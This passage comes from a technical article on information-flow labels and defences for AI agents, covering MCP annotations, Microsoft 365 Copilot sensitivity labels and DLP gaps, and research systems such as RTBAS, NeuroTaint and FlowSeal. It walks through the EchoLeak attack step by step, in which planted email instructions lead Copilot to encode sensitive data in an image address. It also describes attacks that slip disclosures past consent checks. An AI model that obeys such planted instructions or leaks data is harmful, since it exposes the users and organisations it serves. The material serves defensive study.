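Microsoft suggests inferring labels from tool annotations, short descriptions that MCP servers can already attach to their tools. These cover properties such as whether a tool is read-only, can destroy something, or deals with an "open world" of outside parties. An agent could mark results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private, and assume that any argument may reappear in the result. It could run read-only tools freely if they stay within a closed system, pass only public arguments to read-only tools that are open-world, and ask the user before any destructive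 call.

By default, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project cautiously assumes that a tool without annotations may change or destroy things and contact outsiders. Under Microsoft's rules, a web tool with no annotations would therefore return untrusted data, and the agent might ask the user before every call to it. If `read_file` required a login, its results would also be treated as private.

Annotations have two weaknesses as a source of labels. First, a dishonest server can describe a tool as closed and read-only, then send the tool's arguments to an attacker. The protocol therefore requires agents to distrust annotations from untrusted servers. Second, honest developers may disagree about what counts as open. A mail-reading tool connects only to the user's mailbox, so its developer could reasonably call it closed, and emails from strangers would then not be labeled untrusted.

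### Experimental flags and a draft standard

Microsoft and GitHub still treat these features as experiments. The Agent Framework module has shipped in the core Python package since version 1.3.0, and Microsoft has promised a version for its .NET platform. GitHub's server sends labels only if the user's configuration includes the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, keeps a context label and checks it only when the user starts the program with the flag `FIDES_IFC=true`. Even then, it has policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools and none for other servers.

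Labelling has developed faster than enforcement. On 18 May 2026, the server's labelling code had four functions, covering the user's profile, file contents, lists of issues and searches. By version 1.3.0 it had seventeen, including ones for commits, logs, releases and security alerts. But the code only attaches labels, so an agent that ignores them can still publish private data the way Claude Desktop did.

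Microsoft describes support in two of its own group's agent products, Copilot CLI and agents built with Agent Framework. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare take part in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group on tool annotations, but this doesn't mean that their agents check labels. The MCP project reported in March 2026 that many servers omit the existing annotations and that agents differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmation prompts a nuisance and rely on isolating the agent from the rest of the machine, while large companies want more annotations than the protocol has.

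SEP-1913, a proposal to add trust and sensitivity labels to the protocol itself, was still a draft that month. GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps in their own products. A November 2025 summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists marks for sensitive and private results, separate marks for the items in a mixed result, and rules for carrying these marks through a session. The interest groups on annotations and security share the proposal, according to the Model Context Protocol project, and a contributor, kapil8811, has submitted a Python library that implements it. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal covering its own labels and policies.

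Both proposals must overcome an objection that the protocol's maintainers have raised about annotations in general. They want an annotation to remain useful even if some servers get it wrong, and they think anything that has to be true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. A confidentiality label has to be true, because one private file marked public defeats the check. Agents can therefore rely on such labels only from servers they already have reason to trust, for example when one company runs both the agent and the server. For that case, the maintainers suggest using `_meta` as it is, but they point out that an off-the-shelf agent won't read a field it doesn't recognize.

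## Microsoft 365 Copilot: labels that people put on documents

Microsoft runs both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the data store it draws on, as parts of Microsoft 365, its office software for organisations. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions and drafts documents using their mail, files, calendars and chats. Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for managing company data, lets an organisation define sensitivity labels such as "Public", "Internal" and "Highly Confidential". A sensitivity label stays with the document, whereas GitHub's server works out a label each time an agent requests something. Some of the data Copilot uses was labelled before Copilot existed, and whoever chose a label may have been thinking only of human readers.

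### How a document gets its label

An author can pick a label from a menu in Word or Outlook. An administrator can set a default for new documents, and the owner of a library in SharePoint, Microsoft's store for shared files, can set one for that library. Microsoft (2025) describes the library default as a way to label every unprotected Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF file in the library at once.

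Purview can also label files automatically if they contain "sensitive information types", such as credit card and passport numbers, or if they match a trainable classifier, which learns to recognise a kind of document from examples. Administrators give each label a priority number, usually higher for more sensitive content. Microsoft now lets automatic labelling replace a label of lower priority even if a person chose it. This corrects careless labelling, but it also means that a classifier's mistake can replace a label chosen by someone who knew what the document was for.

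Some data never gets a label. *Control 2.2*, a troubleshooting guide for administrators, warns that files may bypass labelling if they come from another system, from an automated process or from the program that synchronises a computer's folders. It recommends searching for unlabelled files every week. Items also don't inherit the label of the container that holds them. If a company labels a Teams workspace "Confidential", Copilot can summarise the messages in its channels without showing a label.

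Microsoft's guide to these protections gives no figures for the share of sensitive files without a label or for the classifiers' error rates. An organisation can estimate both by asking people who know the material to check a random sample of its files. The sample has to include unlabelled files, because checking only labelled ones would reveal false alarms but no misses. The miss rate is likely to vary by subject. For example, a pattern can find a card number but won't match a merger memo that uses a code name for the other company.

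### What Copilot checks before using a document

Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, so it never returns a file she couldn't open herself. A label can also encrypt a file and set usage rights for each permitted reader. The VIEW right lets a reader open the file, and EXTRACT lets her copy text from it. Other rights cover actions such as forwarding. These separate permissions on one file correspond to Denning's distinction between access to information and its dissemination.

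As Microsoft explains, Copilot needs the user to have both VIEW and EXTRACT before it will return text from an encrypted document. An organisation can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a particular label, encrypted or not. For a user who can open the document, the usual results are:

| Protection on the document | What Copilot does |
|---|---|
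| Label without encryption or a matching DLP policy | uses the text |
| Encryption granting VIEW and EXTRACT | uses the text |
| Encryption granting VIEW only | may give a link, but no summary |
| Label named in a DLP policy | may give a link, but no summary |
| Double Key Encryption, for the most sensitive data | cannot read the document |

The first row is easy to overlook. A label named "Highly Confidential" may be applied to a file without restrictive usage rights or a DLP rule to enforce it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check both before promising their lawyers that Copilot cannot read the file.

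The checks also have documented exceptions. If an author restricts copying separately from the label, Copilot Chat may still return the text. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from the open tab without the EXTRACT right unless the company has set up DLP there.

DLP policies also have gaps. Microsoft says they cover email sent since the start of 2025 but not calendar invitations, and they don't inspect files that a user uploads into a prompt. An excluded file can still appear among an answer's citations, so a title that names the company could reveal a planned merger.

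These policies also do not cover files without labels. The rule for card numbers checks only what the user types into the prompt, and the rule for files checks only labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a DLP control for Cowork, another of its AI tools. The control would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that both the preview and the general release will come in January 2027.

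### One priority order and two lists of readers

When a user asks Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook to create something from a labelled file, the new content inherits the file's label and protection. If Copilot uses several files, it applies the label with the highest priority. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft extended the rule to other files Copilot generates, and that users see a notice if Copilot cannot apply the label.

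The inherited label replaces a lower-priority label on the new document but not a higher-priority one. Microsoft says that Copilot in its office apps doesn't add the text if it can't apply the label, for example because the user isn't allowed to use that label. This is a safer default than Agent Framework's treatment of missing labels.

Taking the highest-priority label gives the same result as a lattice join if each step up the order removes readers and adds none. For example, if all staff can read "Internal" documents and only the directors can read "Board only" documents, the rule correctly restricts a document based on both to the directors. The rule fails when two labels share some readers but each also has readers the other lacks.

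Suppose a company lets A, B and C read documents labeled "Finance" and lets B, C and D read documents labeled "Legal". The company considers the two labels equally sensitive, but Purview keeps labels in a single order, so an administrator has to put one above the other. B asks Copilot to draft a report from a Finance document and a Legal document.

| Rule | Readers of the report | Unintended access |
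|---|---|---|
| Highest priority, Legal above Finance | {B, C, D} | D can read financial material |
| Highest priority, Finance above Legal | {A, B, C} | A can read legal material |
| Lattice join | {B, C} | none |

Neither order is safe. If Legal is higher and B sends the report to D, the encryption lets D open it, although D could not have opened the financial document. The company could define a third label for B and C, but Copilot would not select it because it chooses among the labels on the sources. Covering every combination of ten such labels could also require 1,013 extra labels. A system that stores lists of readers and intersects them, like that of Costa and colleagues, needs no extra labels.

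A label can let a document's author choose who may open the document, so Purview can store a separate list of readers for each one. Copilot does not intersect these lists. It cannot inherit this kind of protection, so the user cannot put the text into a new document, even if all the sources have the same readers.

These rules apply to Copilot's own features. In its guidance for other agents, Microsoft warns that without explicit inheritance requirements, each development team will decide for itself which label a summary should get.

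### EchoLeak: a leak that required no wrong label

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot that they called EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published the attack in June. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* lists the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

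Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack from the discoverers' side:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions doesn't catch them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some ordinary subject, such as leave of absence. Copilot searches her data for relevant text and retrieves part of the attacker's email.
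3. The model follows the instructions. It picks the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends the information out. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the browser is allowed to contact, which forwards it to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Ravia says that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft confirmed that it affected no customers.

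The sensitivity labels could all have been correct. The employee was entitled to the data, so Copilot was right to retrieve it for her. Displaying a "Confidential" label on the answer would not have stopped her browser from loading an image. Copilot had no integrity label on the outside email and no confidentiality check on the image request, so the failure was in enforcement at the sink. The permitted-flow policy in FIDES would have blocked the request because the attacker was not a permitted reader.

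Usage rights could have limited the damage. If this employee had lacked the EXTRACT right to a document, it should not have entered the model's context, so the attacker could not have obtained it, but Copilot also could not have summarised it for her.

Microsoft (2026) has since announced a DLP option that stops Copilot from using email from external or untrusted domains. The option is off by default, and Microsoft has postponed its general release to June 2027. It would keep an email like EchoLeak's from reaching the model, but Copilot could no longer summarize emails from customers. As with f-secure, an attacker's text would probably still reach the model if a colleague forwarded it.

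The sink also remains a problem. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after a single click.

### Confidential mail in two folders

In the second failure, which involved no attacker, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled "Confidential" in early 2026 for organisations whose DLP policies should have prevented it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), by an administrator whose organisation was on Microsoft's list of those affected, quotes Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February. The advisory attributes the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Customers had reported the problem on 21 January.

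The advisory text quoted by Windows Central confirms that the labels were present and the policies were in place. Only enforcement failed, apparently just in those two folders. Microsoft had scheduled this email protection for general release in August 2025, about five months before the first reports. Office365ITPros asks whether the error was there from the start or came with a later change.

By the time the administrator tested his own system, the fix had reached it. He sent a message labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft was still distributing the fix on 10 February.

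The emails were in the user's own mailbox, so summarising them did not in itself show them to anyone new. The more serious problem was that the failure put emails the company's policy had excluded into the model's context, where an attack like EchoLeak could have reached them during those weeks.

### One label for every sentence

In Copilot, a label on a meeting invitation covers only the body, not the date, time or recipients. An employee who asks which meetings she has on Monday therefore gets an answer with no label, while an answer about the agenda has one. This resembles how FIDES labels fields separately, and it is possible because an invitation is divided into fields.

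A Word report usually has one label for all its text. If a confidential report contains a director's salary and the company's public address, and Copilot copies only the address into a letter, the letter still inherits "Confidential". Copilot at Work's *Copilot for Microsoft 365* argues that the highest label among several files isn't always right for a document made from them. The combination may be more sensitive than any of its parts, as when separate travel bookings together reveal a merger, and a join wouldn't account for this either.

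The user can change the label a draft inherits, or remove it if her organisation doesn't require one. Doing so declassifies the draft, and she can judge that decision properly only if she knows which parts of the sources Copilot used. She may not know, because she may have asked for the draft to avoid reading the sources.

If a label includes encryption, its usage rights list who may open the document. An agent could compare that list with the recipients of an outgoing email, as FIDES does. A label without encryption supplies only a name and a rank, so someone has to write a separate rule for whether, for example, an accountant outside the company may see a document labeled "Confidential".

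A full list of permitted readers protects a file only if the agent checks it against everyone who will see the answer. Channel Agent, which answers questions inside a Teams channel, checks whether the asker has the EXTRACT right but not whether everyone else in the channel may read the source. It can therefore show a summary of a restricted file to colleagues who cannot open the file. Microsoft warns the asker of this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off, but they cannot use a DLP policy to keep particular labelled files out of its summaries.

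## Permissive propagation and NeuroTaint: which inputs a model's answer came from

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues label each reply with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. Similarly, a letter that Copilot drafts from a report inherits the report's label. This keeps private content from losing its label, but it can make a reply's label much more restrictive than necessary.

Suppose B asks A's assistant how many days of leave staff may carry over to next year. The assistant searches the company's files and retrieves twenty documents. Nineteen are open to all staff, including the handbook that answers the question. The twentieth is a secret letter from the board, which matched the search because it mentions somebody's leave. The assistant's answer comes from the handbook, but the answer is labeled secret, so the assistant can't send it to B.

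This becomes more likely as a search returns more results. If one document in twenty is secret and searches return secret documents at that rate, a search with twenty results will include at least one secret document 64% of the time.

FIDES could keep the letter in a variable, but its model would have to decide whether the letter matters without reading it. Other researchers have tried to identify which inputs an answer depends on, so that the answer needs only those inputs' labels.

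### Answering again from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller set of documents that would have supported the same answer. For B's question, their method works like this:

1. The model answers from all twenty documents.
2. The system calculates how probable the model finds that same answer when it has only the nineteen public documents.
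3. If the answer is nearly as probable as before, the model answers the question again from the nineteen.
4. The system discards the first answer and returns the second one with a public label.

To make "nearly" precise, let *x* be the question, *y* the first answer and *C* the full set of documents. For a less restrictive label *L*′, let *C*′ be the documents whose labels are at or below *L*′. The system accepts *L*′ if

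*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*′) ≤ λ

Here *U* is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 4 if it gave every token a probability of 1/4. The developer sets the tolerance λ, and the researchers found that accuracy fell sharply when λ was much too high or too low.

Twenty documents have more than a million subsets, so testing each one is impractical. Siddiqui and colleagues search over labels instead. With only "public" and "secret", the only smaller set worth testing is the nineteen public documents. With more labels, the search moves step by step to less restrictive ones and abandons a branch when the answer falls outside the tolerance. This finds every minimal label if extra documents never make an answer worse, but they sometimes do, so the search can miss a usable label.

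It can also find several sets of documents that are each enough to produce the answer. Suppose document 1 has one person's details, documents 2 and 3 each have half of a second person's details, and document 4 has all of the second person's details. A question about both people can be answered from documents 1, 2 and 3 or from documents 1 and 4. If each document has its own label, neither set's combined label is less restrictive than the other's, so the application has to choose between them.

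### Why the first answer has to go

The model had the board's letter in its context when it wrote the first answer. The letter may have affected the wording even if the public documents would have supported the same answer, and a planted instruction could have made the model hide something in that answer. The second answer can't contain anything from the letter because the model wrote it without receiving the letter.

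This makes a fallible search acceptable. Siddiqui and colleagues say that theirs can make mistakes and that an attacker could mislead it. If it wrongly drops a document the answer needed, B gets a worse answer, but the label on that answer is still correct.

The choice of label can still reveal something, because the search compares each smaller set with the first answer, which the secret letter may have affected. Suppose B asks whether the office is closing. If there is nothing about a closure in the letter, the assistant replies from public documents. If the letter contains news of the closure, the public documents no longer support the first answer, so the label stays secret and B can learn from getting no reply. FIDES also permits this sort of implicit flow, and regeneration doesn't remove it.

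### Results with Llama 2

The experiments, from 2024, used the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are far weaker than current models. In the first experiment, each question came with 14 synthetic documents, each with its own label, giving about 16,000 possible combinations. The search found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of questions with both models. When the researchers asked the models which documents they had used, the smaller one was right 1.6% of the time and the larger one 12.7%. Newer models would probably do better, but the smaller model was good enough for the search.

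Real prose was harder for the search. The researchers paired reliable news articles with unreliable ones on similar topics and used GPT-4 to write 3,465 questions. The reliable article was enough to answer 647 of these, so their labels could be improved. The search improved the label for 57% of the 647 with the small model and 39% with the large one. But among the cases where it chose the better label, it had dropped a label that the answer needed in 23% with the small model and 19% with the large one. Without the second answer, the system would have marked untrusted content as trusted in each of those cases.

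Siddiqui and colleagues also wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searches the web, a mailbox or a calendar. In one, the assistant looks up the population of New York and gets a trusted and an untrusted result. Both give a figure, so the assistant can answer from the trusted one alone. They report a less restrictive label than their baseline's in more than 85% of cases. Only 20 of the conversations had room for improvement, so one conversation changes the percentage by several points.

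Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could accommodate this method, but they left it out for simplicity.

### RTBAS: hiding what a tool call doesn't need

Siddiqui and colleagues label one answer at a time. They do not say how to carry the label through later tool calls or how to check it against a policy. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply a similar idea to a whole agent run. Before each step, their system goes through the following:

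1. A screener reads the conversation, which consists of labelled regions such as messages or parts of tool results, and selects the regions that the next step depends on.
2. The system takes the join of those regions' labels.
3. It hides every region whose label is not at or below that join. An irrelevant region with a permissive label stays visible, because it can do no harm.
4. The model reads what remains and requests its tool calls.
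5. If the join is too restrictive for a call's policy, the system asks the user. Otherwise the call runs.
6. The call's result gets the join of its own label and the label from step 2.

In the earlier example, the assistant couldn't move A's dentist appointment after reading three strangers' emails. In RTBAS, the screener should find that moving the appointment depends only on A's request. The system then hides the emails while the model writes the call, and labels the call trusted. If a planted instruction causes the screener to mark the emails as relevant, the system labels the call untrusted and A has to approve it.

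Hiding the regions has the same purpose as the second answer in the earlier method. Zhong and colleagues say that a screener's mistakes therefore cannot compromise security. Selecting too much causes unnecessary questions, and selecting too little leaves the model without information it needs. Their security claim holds for content copied from a hidden region. But the screener has read everything, so its selection can still depend on a secret or on an attacker's text.

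Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model, which receives the conversation with a numbered marker around each region and must return the numbers of the relevant ones. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder an output would be to predict if a piece of the input were missing. Since the internals of commercial models aren't available, the researchers used OPT-125m, a tiny open model, to calculate the scores for conversations by GPT-4o and Claude.

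The scores partly distinguished data that a tool call depended on from unrelated data. On a scale where the most influential token scores 1, between 74% and 86% of the attention on unrelated data scored below 0.2. For data that the call did depend on, the share was 14% with GPT-4o but 44% with Claude, so the scores for the two kinds of data overlapped considerably. A small neural network trained on these scores reached 81% accuracy on test data. That error rate would be alarming if each mistake leaked data, but here a mistake leads to a question or a poorer result.

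On AgentDojo, RTBAS prevented all the targeted attacks, and its task completion under attack fell by about 2%. The researchers combined the benchmark's 79 user tasks with planted instructions to make 629 tests. They also wrote tests for accidental leaks of private data in three domains. In all but one task, RTBAS let the same calls run without confirmation as a perfect dependency detector would have.

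Some tasks require untrusted data to affect an action. If the user asks the assistant to find a recipe and buy the ingredients, the shopping list has to come from a stranger's web page. RTBAS prompts the user to confirm the purchase, so the protection then depends on whether she reads the list.

Zhong and colleagues also criticise the earlier method for its extra model calls, which they put at 16 to 64 for a lattice with four to six levels, while their screener needs only one. Siddiqui and colleagues, by contrast, say the number of calls never exceeds the number of labels in the lattice, and that the search stops early when the labels form a single order. Their method does need many calls when there are many incomparable labels, such as different lists of readers.

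### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after a run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run and reports which untrusted sources influenced which sinks, without hiding or blocking anything. It looks for text that the agent passed on, decisions the text affected, and data that went through storage before reaching a sink.

For passed-on text, NeuroTaint compares each sink's arguments with the source in four ways, starting with the cheapest:

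- It adds a unique marker to the source text and checks whether the marker reappears.
- It looks for sequences of characters that the two texts share.
- It converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how close they are. This can catch a paraphrase with no words in common.
- It splits a long source into pieces and compares each piece separately, since one planted sentence hardly affects the embedding of a whole web page.

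Sometimes the source affects only the agent's decision. In one test, a search result tells the agent to send its research to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent complies, but the data it sends contains none of the instruction's text. If the text comparisons find no match, NeuroTaint replaces the search result with a neutral one, such as a message that there were no results, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the tool call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint treats that as evidence that the search result influenced the call.

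According to the prompt Cai and colleagues print, the model predicts what the agent would have done rather than running the agent again. The model also reports its own confidence, which nobody has calibrated. When several sources reach the same sink, NeuroTaint tests them one at a time.

For storage, NeuroTaint keeps a graph of which tool results fed into which later steps. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source labels beside the stored text, and it restores them when the agent reads the text back. In the researchers' example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on Monday and uses it in a report three days later. With the saved labels, an auditor can trace the report to Monday's document. (Systems that protect such lineage records against tampering come later.)

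### TaintBench and its errors

Cai and colleagues found no benchmark that recorded whether information had travelled from a source to a sink, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks, adapted from a common set of templates. Half are meant to contain a flow. In most of the others, the agent uses a source and a sink but passes no information between them. Two of the researchers reviewed every template and a selection of runs, and they finalized the labels before comparing detectors.

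The NeuroTaint evaluation ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and took the majority verdict. The baseline, which the paper calls FIDES, treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct, compared with 54.0% and 50.5% for the baseline. This table groups the errors by type of scenario.

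| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint's errors | Baseline's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flow present** | | *missed* | *missed* |
| Text copied in whole or part | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Evidence spread over fragments | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Paraphrase, often over several steps | 45 | 8 | 11 |
| Source marked trusted or unlabelled | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Flow through memory or another agent | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 3 | 23 |
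| **No flow** | | *false alarms* | *false alarms* |
| Source and sink used, nothing passed | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could write unaided | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output merely resembled the source. These make up 7% of the scenarios without a flow, so they barely lower the overall score. Such cases may be much more common in an office, where an agent that reads several documents about a project and then writes about it will produce text similar to all of them.

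The low number of false alarms may also be partly due to the choice of threshold. Most of the evaluation required a similarity of 0.60 to report a paraphrase, but the threshold for "safe-control policies" was 0.95. If those policies are for scenarios without a flow, as their name suggests, the detector was less likely to raise false alarms in the evaluation than it would be in use, where it couldn't know in advance which cases have no flow.

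The baseline is also a poor stand-in for the planner that Costa and colleagues built. It flagged nothing in the 80 scenarios based on Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern, apparently because of a problem connecting it to those frameworks. These scenarios account for 40 of its 92 misses. A more basic difference is that FIDES's ordinary loop labels a call according to everything in the context, so it would mark the redirected call above as untrusted regardless of why the model made it. It would miss far fewer single-session flows than the baseline did, but it would also flag nearly all the scenarios in which a source and a sink appear with nothing passing between them.

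NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on two older benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. NeuroTaint is better at distinguishing real flows from merely possible ones, which those benchmarks don't test.

With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate on TaintBench fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model refusing some attacks before they reached a sink. Their explanation is plausible, but TaintBench labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, so the detection rate doesn't distinguish flows that NeuroTaint missed from flows that never happened.

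The audit took about a quarter of a second per step. It happens after the run, so any leak it finds has already occurred. The researchers also gave the 203 flagged runs to language models to decide which actions a filter should block. GPT-4.1 mini let through 61 of the 187 real flows, while Claude Opus 4.6 let through eight. Neither blocked any of the 16 false alarms.

### FlowSeal: a model that checks each outgoing message

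A system can ask a model for such a judgement before an agent sends a message. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, do this with FlowSeal, a defence for personal agents that hold private records and deal with outsiders. They began by attacking earlier defences, which tell the agent's model to check for consent whenever someone requests private information. Their attacks avoid anything the model would recognise as a request. One presents the disclosure as joint work on a shared page, one gets the agent to reveal facts through its edits, and one splits the request and the disclosure across two channels.

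FlowSeal puts the check outside the agent's model. Someone registers the sensitive records in advance, or software derives them from existing access lists. Ordinary code then does most of the work:

1. When the agent reads something, the code compares the result with the registered records and notes which of them the agent has now seen.
2. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code stops the call and looks up the destination. Trusted recipients get the message and blacklisted ones don't.
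3. For anyone else, the code sends the proposed message and the protected records that the agent has read to a separate model, the checker.
4. The checker answers with one word, depending on whether the message reveals or derives from any of the records. The call runs only if the answer is "safe".

The checker doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to sway it. But the outsider may be able to influence the message the checker reads.

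Shim and colleagues call the last step declassification, although the checker decides whether the message contains private data and doesn't authorise its release. They prove that no protected content reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The remaining risk is that the checker makes this mistake, and the proof doesn't establish how large that risk is.

They measured this in simulated conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. The table gives the share of sensitive items leaked, alongside the share leaked with a prompt that sets out a strict consent procedure.

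| Attack | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure through edits | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure on separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

(The paper's text gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% in one place.) In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack through edits obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent with another prompt-based defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal. The researchers did not test planted instructions, which they leave to other defences.

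They also switched off parts of FlowSeal to see what each contributed, using the shared-work attack and a set of harmless requests.

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |

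A checker that always blocks is equivalent to the conservative rule, under which an agent that has read a private record can't write to any recipient who lacks permission. With this checker, the agent completed no tasks. The setting exaggerates how restrictive the rule is, because every recipient was unknown and the records' owners ignored all requests for permission. Still, the harmless tasks didn't require any private information, and the actual checker allowed most of them to go ahead.

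The version that always blocks also leaked slightly more than the complete one, which makes little sense unless differences of about one percentage point are noise. The small differences between attacks in the previous table probably don't mean much either.

FlowSeal was less successful when disclosure was appropriate. In tests where the owner of the records would agree if asked, agents with FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the items, while agents with prompt-based defences shared 61.0% to 85.6%. Shim and colleagues found that agents with FlowSeal asked for consent less often.

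### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as a system in which ordinary code labels each tool call and checks it against the policy before running it. An outsider might persuade the model to request a harmful call, but the model can't change the call's label. Shim and colleagues contradict this description when they distinguish FlowSeal from earlier work. They say that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to their attacks.

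Whether FIDES would stop the attacks depends on its labels and policies. Under permitted flow, an agent that has read a private record could not write to a page that an outsider can see, even if the task appeared innocent. Under a policy that requires only a trusted context, a message from someone labelled as trusted could lead the agent to disclose the record. Shim and colleagues didn't test either case. They left FIDES out of their comparison because it has a different purpose and wouldn't fit their benchmark. Of the two systems, only FlowSeal lets a model's output override a label.

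### Blocking too much or missing a flow

The conservative join doesn't estimate influence, so it can't miss content that passes through the model, but it blocks B's answer about leave along with real leaks. The alternatives here all estimate influence and sometimes get it wrong, with very different consequences. Siddiqui and colleagues and RTBAS use the estimate to decide what the model may read before it writes, so an error lowers quality or leads to an extra question. FlowSeal lets a model that has read the secrets write the message and then uses another model to check whether it is safe, so an error there results in a leak.

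A leak rate of 2.3% is much lower than 75.6%, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 2.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. For data that a determined outsider wants, it seems better to restrict the input and accept some poorer answers. A checker like FlowSeal's is more useful against an agent's own mistakes, or as an additional barrier behind labels. NeuroTaint's estimates are suited to investigating an incident or finding out which flows a policy should cover, where missing a flow is a problem but doesn't itself release any data.

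### Labels that record how much

All these methods decide only whether an input influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that estimate how much information each output contains about each labelled input. The label on the answer about leave might then show that it draws heavily on the handbook and hardly at all on the board's letter, so a policy could allow the answer to go to B.

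*GIF* (2026) calculates such estimates by slightly changing the numbers that represent one part of the prompt inside the model and measuring how far the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. If they barely shift, the estimated flow from that part is small. This method can identify the sentence in a long email that led to a particular tool call, which a label on the whole email can't do.

Someone still has to decide how much information may flow, and the amount is an unreliable guide to harm. Revealing whether a merger is coming takes only one bit, and a threshold low enough to stop that might stop nearly everything else. A measurement based on slight changes to the letter also may not show much about what the model would have written if the letter had been completely different. A strict limit on the form of an answer gives a bound that doesn't depend on such measurements. Small flows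 also add up, so a policy engine that ignored each one would need to keep a running total for every secret and every recipient.

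## A yes-or-no answer from private data: bounding leakage with typed outputs

FIDES strictly limits the form an answer can take. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks her assistant to read her three latest emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to create the calendar event. The assistant needs information from the emails to plan this, but at first it needs only whether any of them contains a request. A quarantined model, like the one in the Dual LLM pattern, can read the emails and return that fact.

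### One bit for the planner

Suppose one email asks for a meeting on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie. FIDES can complete the task in five calls, which look like this with simpler variable names:

```
emails  = read_emails(3)
answer  = query_llm("Does anyone ask for a meeting?", emails, type=bool)
inspect(answer)
details = query_llm("When is it, and who should come?", emails, type=event)
set_event(details)
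```

The first call puts the emails in a hidden variable. In the second, the quarantined model reads them and returns true or false, which FIDES also stores in a variable. The third call opens that variable, so the planner's model receives the word "true" and nothing else from the mailbox. If it receives "false", it stops. In the fourth call, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants. These stay hidden, and the fifth call passes them to the calendar by reference.

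Opening the answer makes the context untrusted, so the trusted-action policy would block the last call. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule for this case because a Boolean (a true-or-false value) is unlikely to work as a prompt injection.

The single bit covers only the decision to create an event. Whoever wrote the email still influences the date, the time and the guest list, and a calendar that sends invitations would pass the details to everyone on that list. A policy has to check these details separately, for example by requiring that every guest already has permission to read the email.

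Costa and colleagues tested a planner without the mechanism that enforces answer types, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. Their results therefore do not measure how well typed answers work in practice.

### How a type restricts an answer

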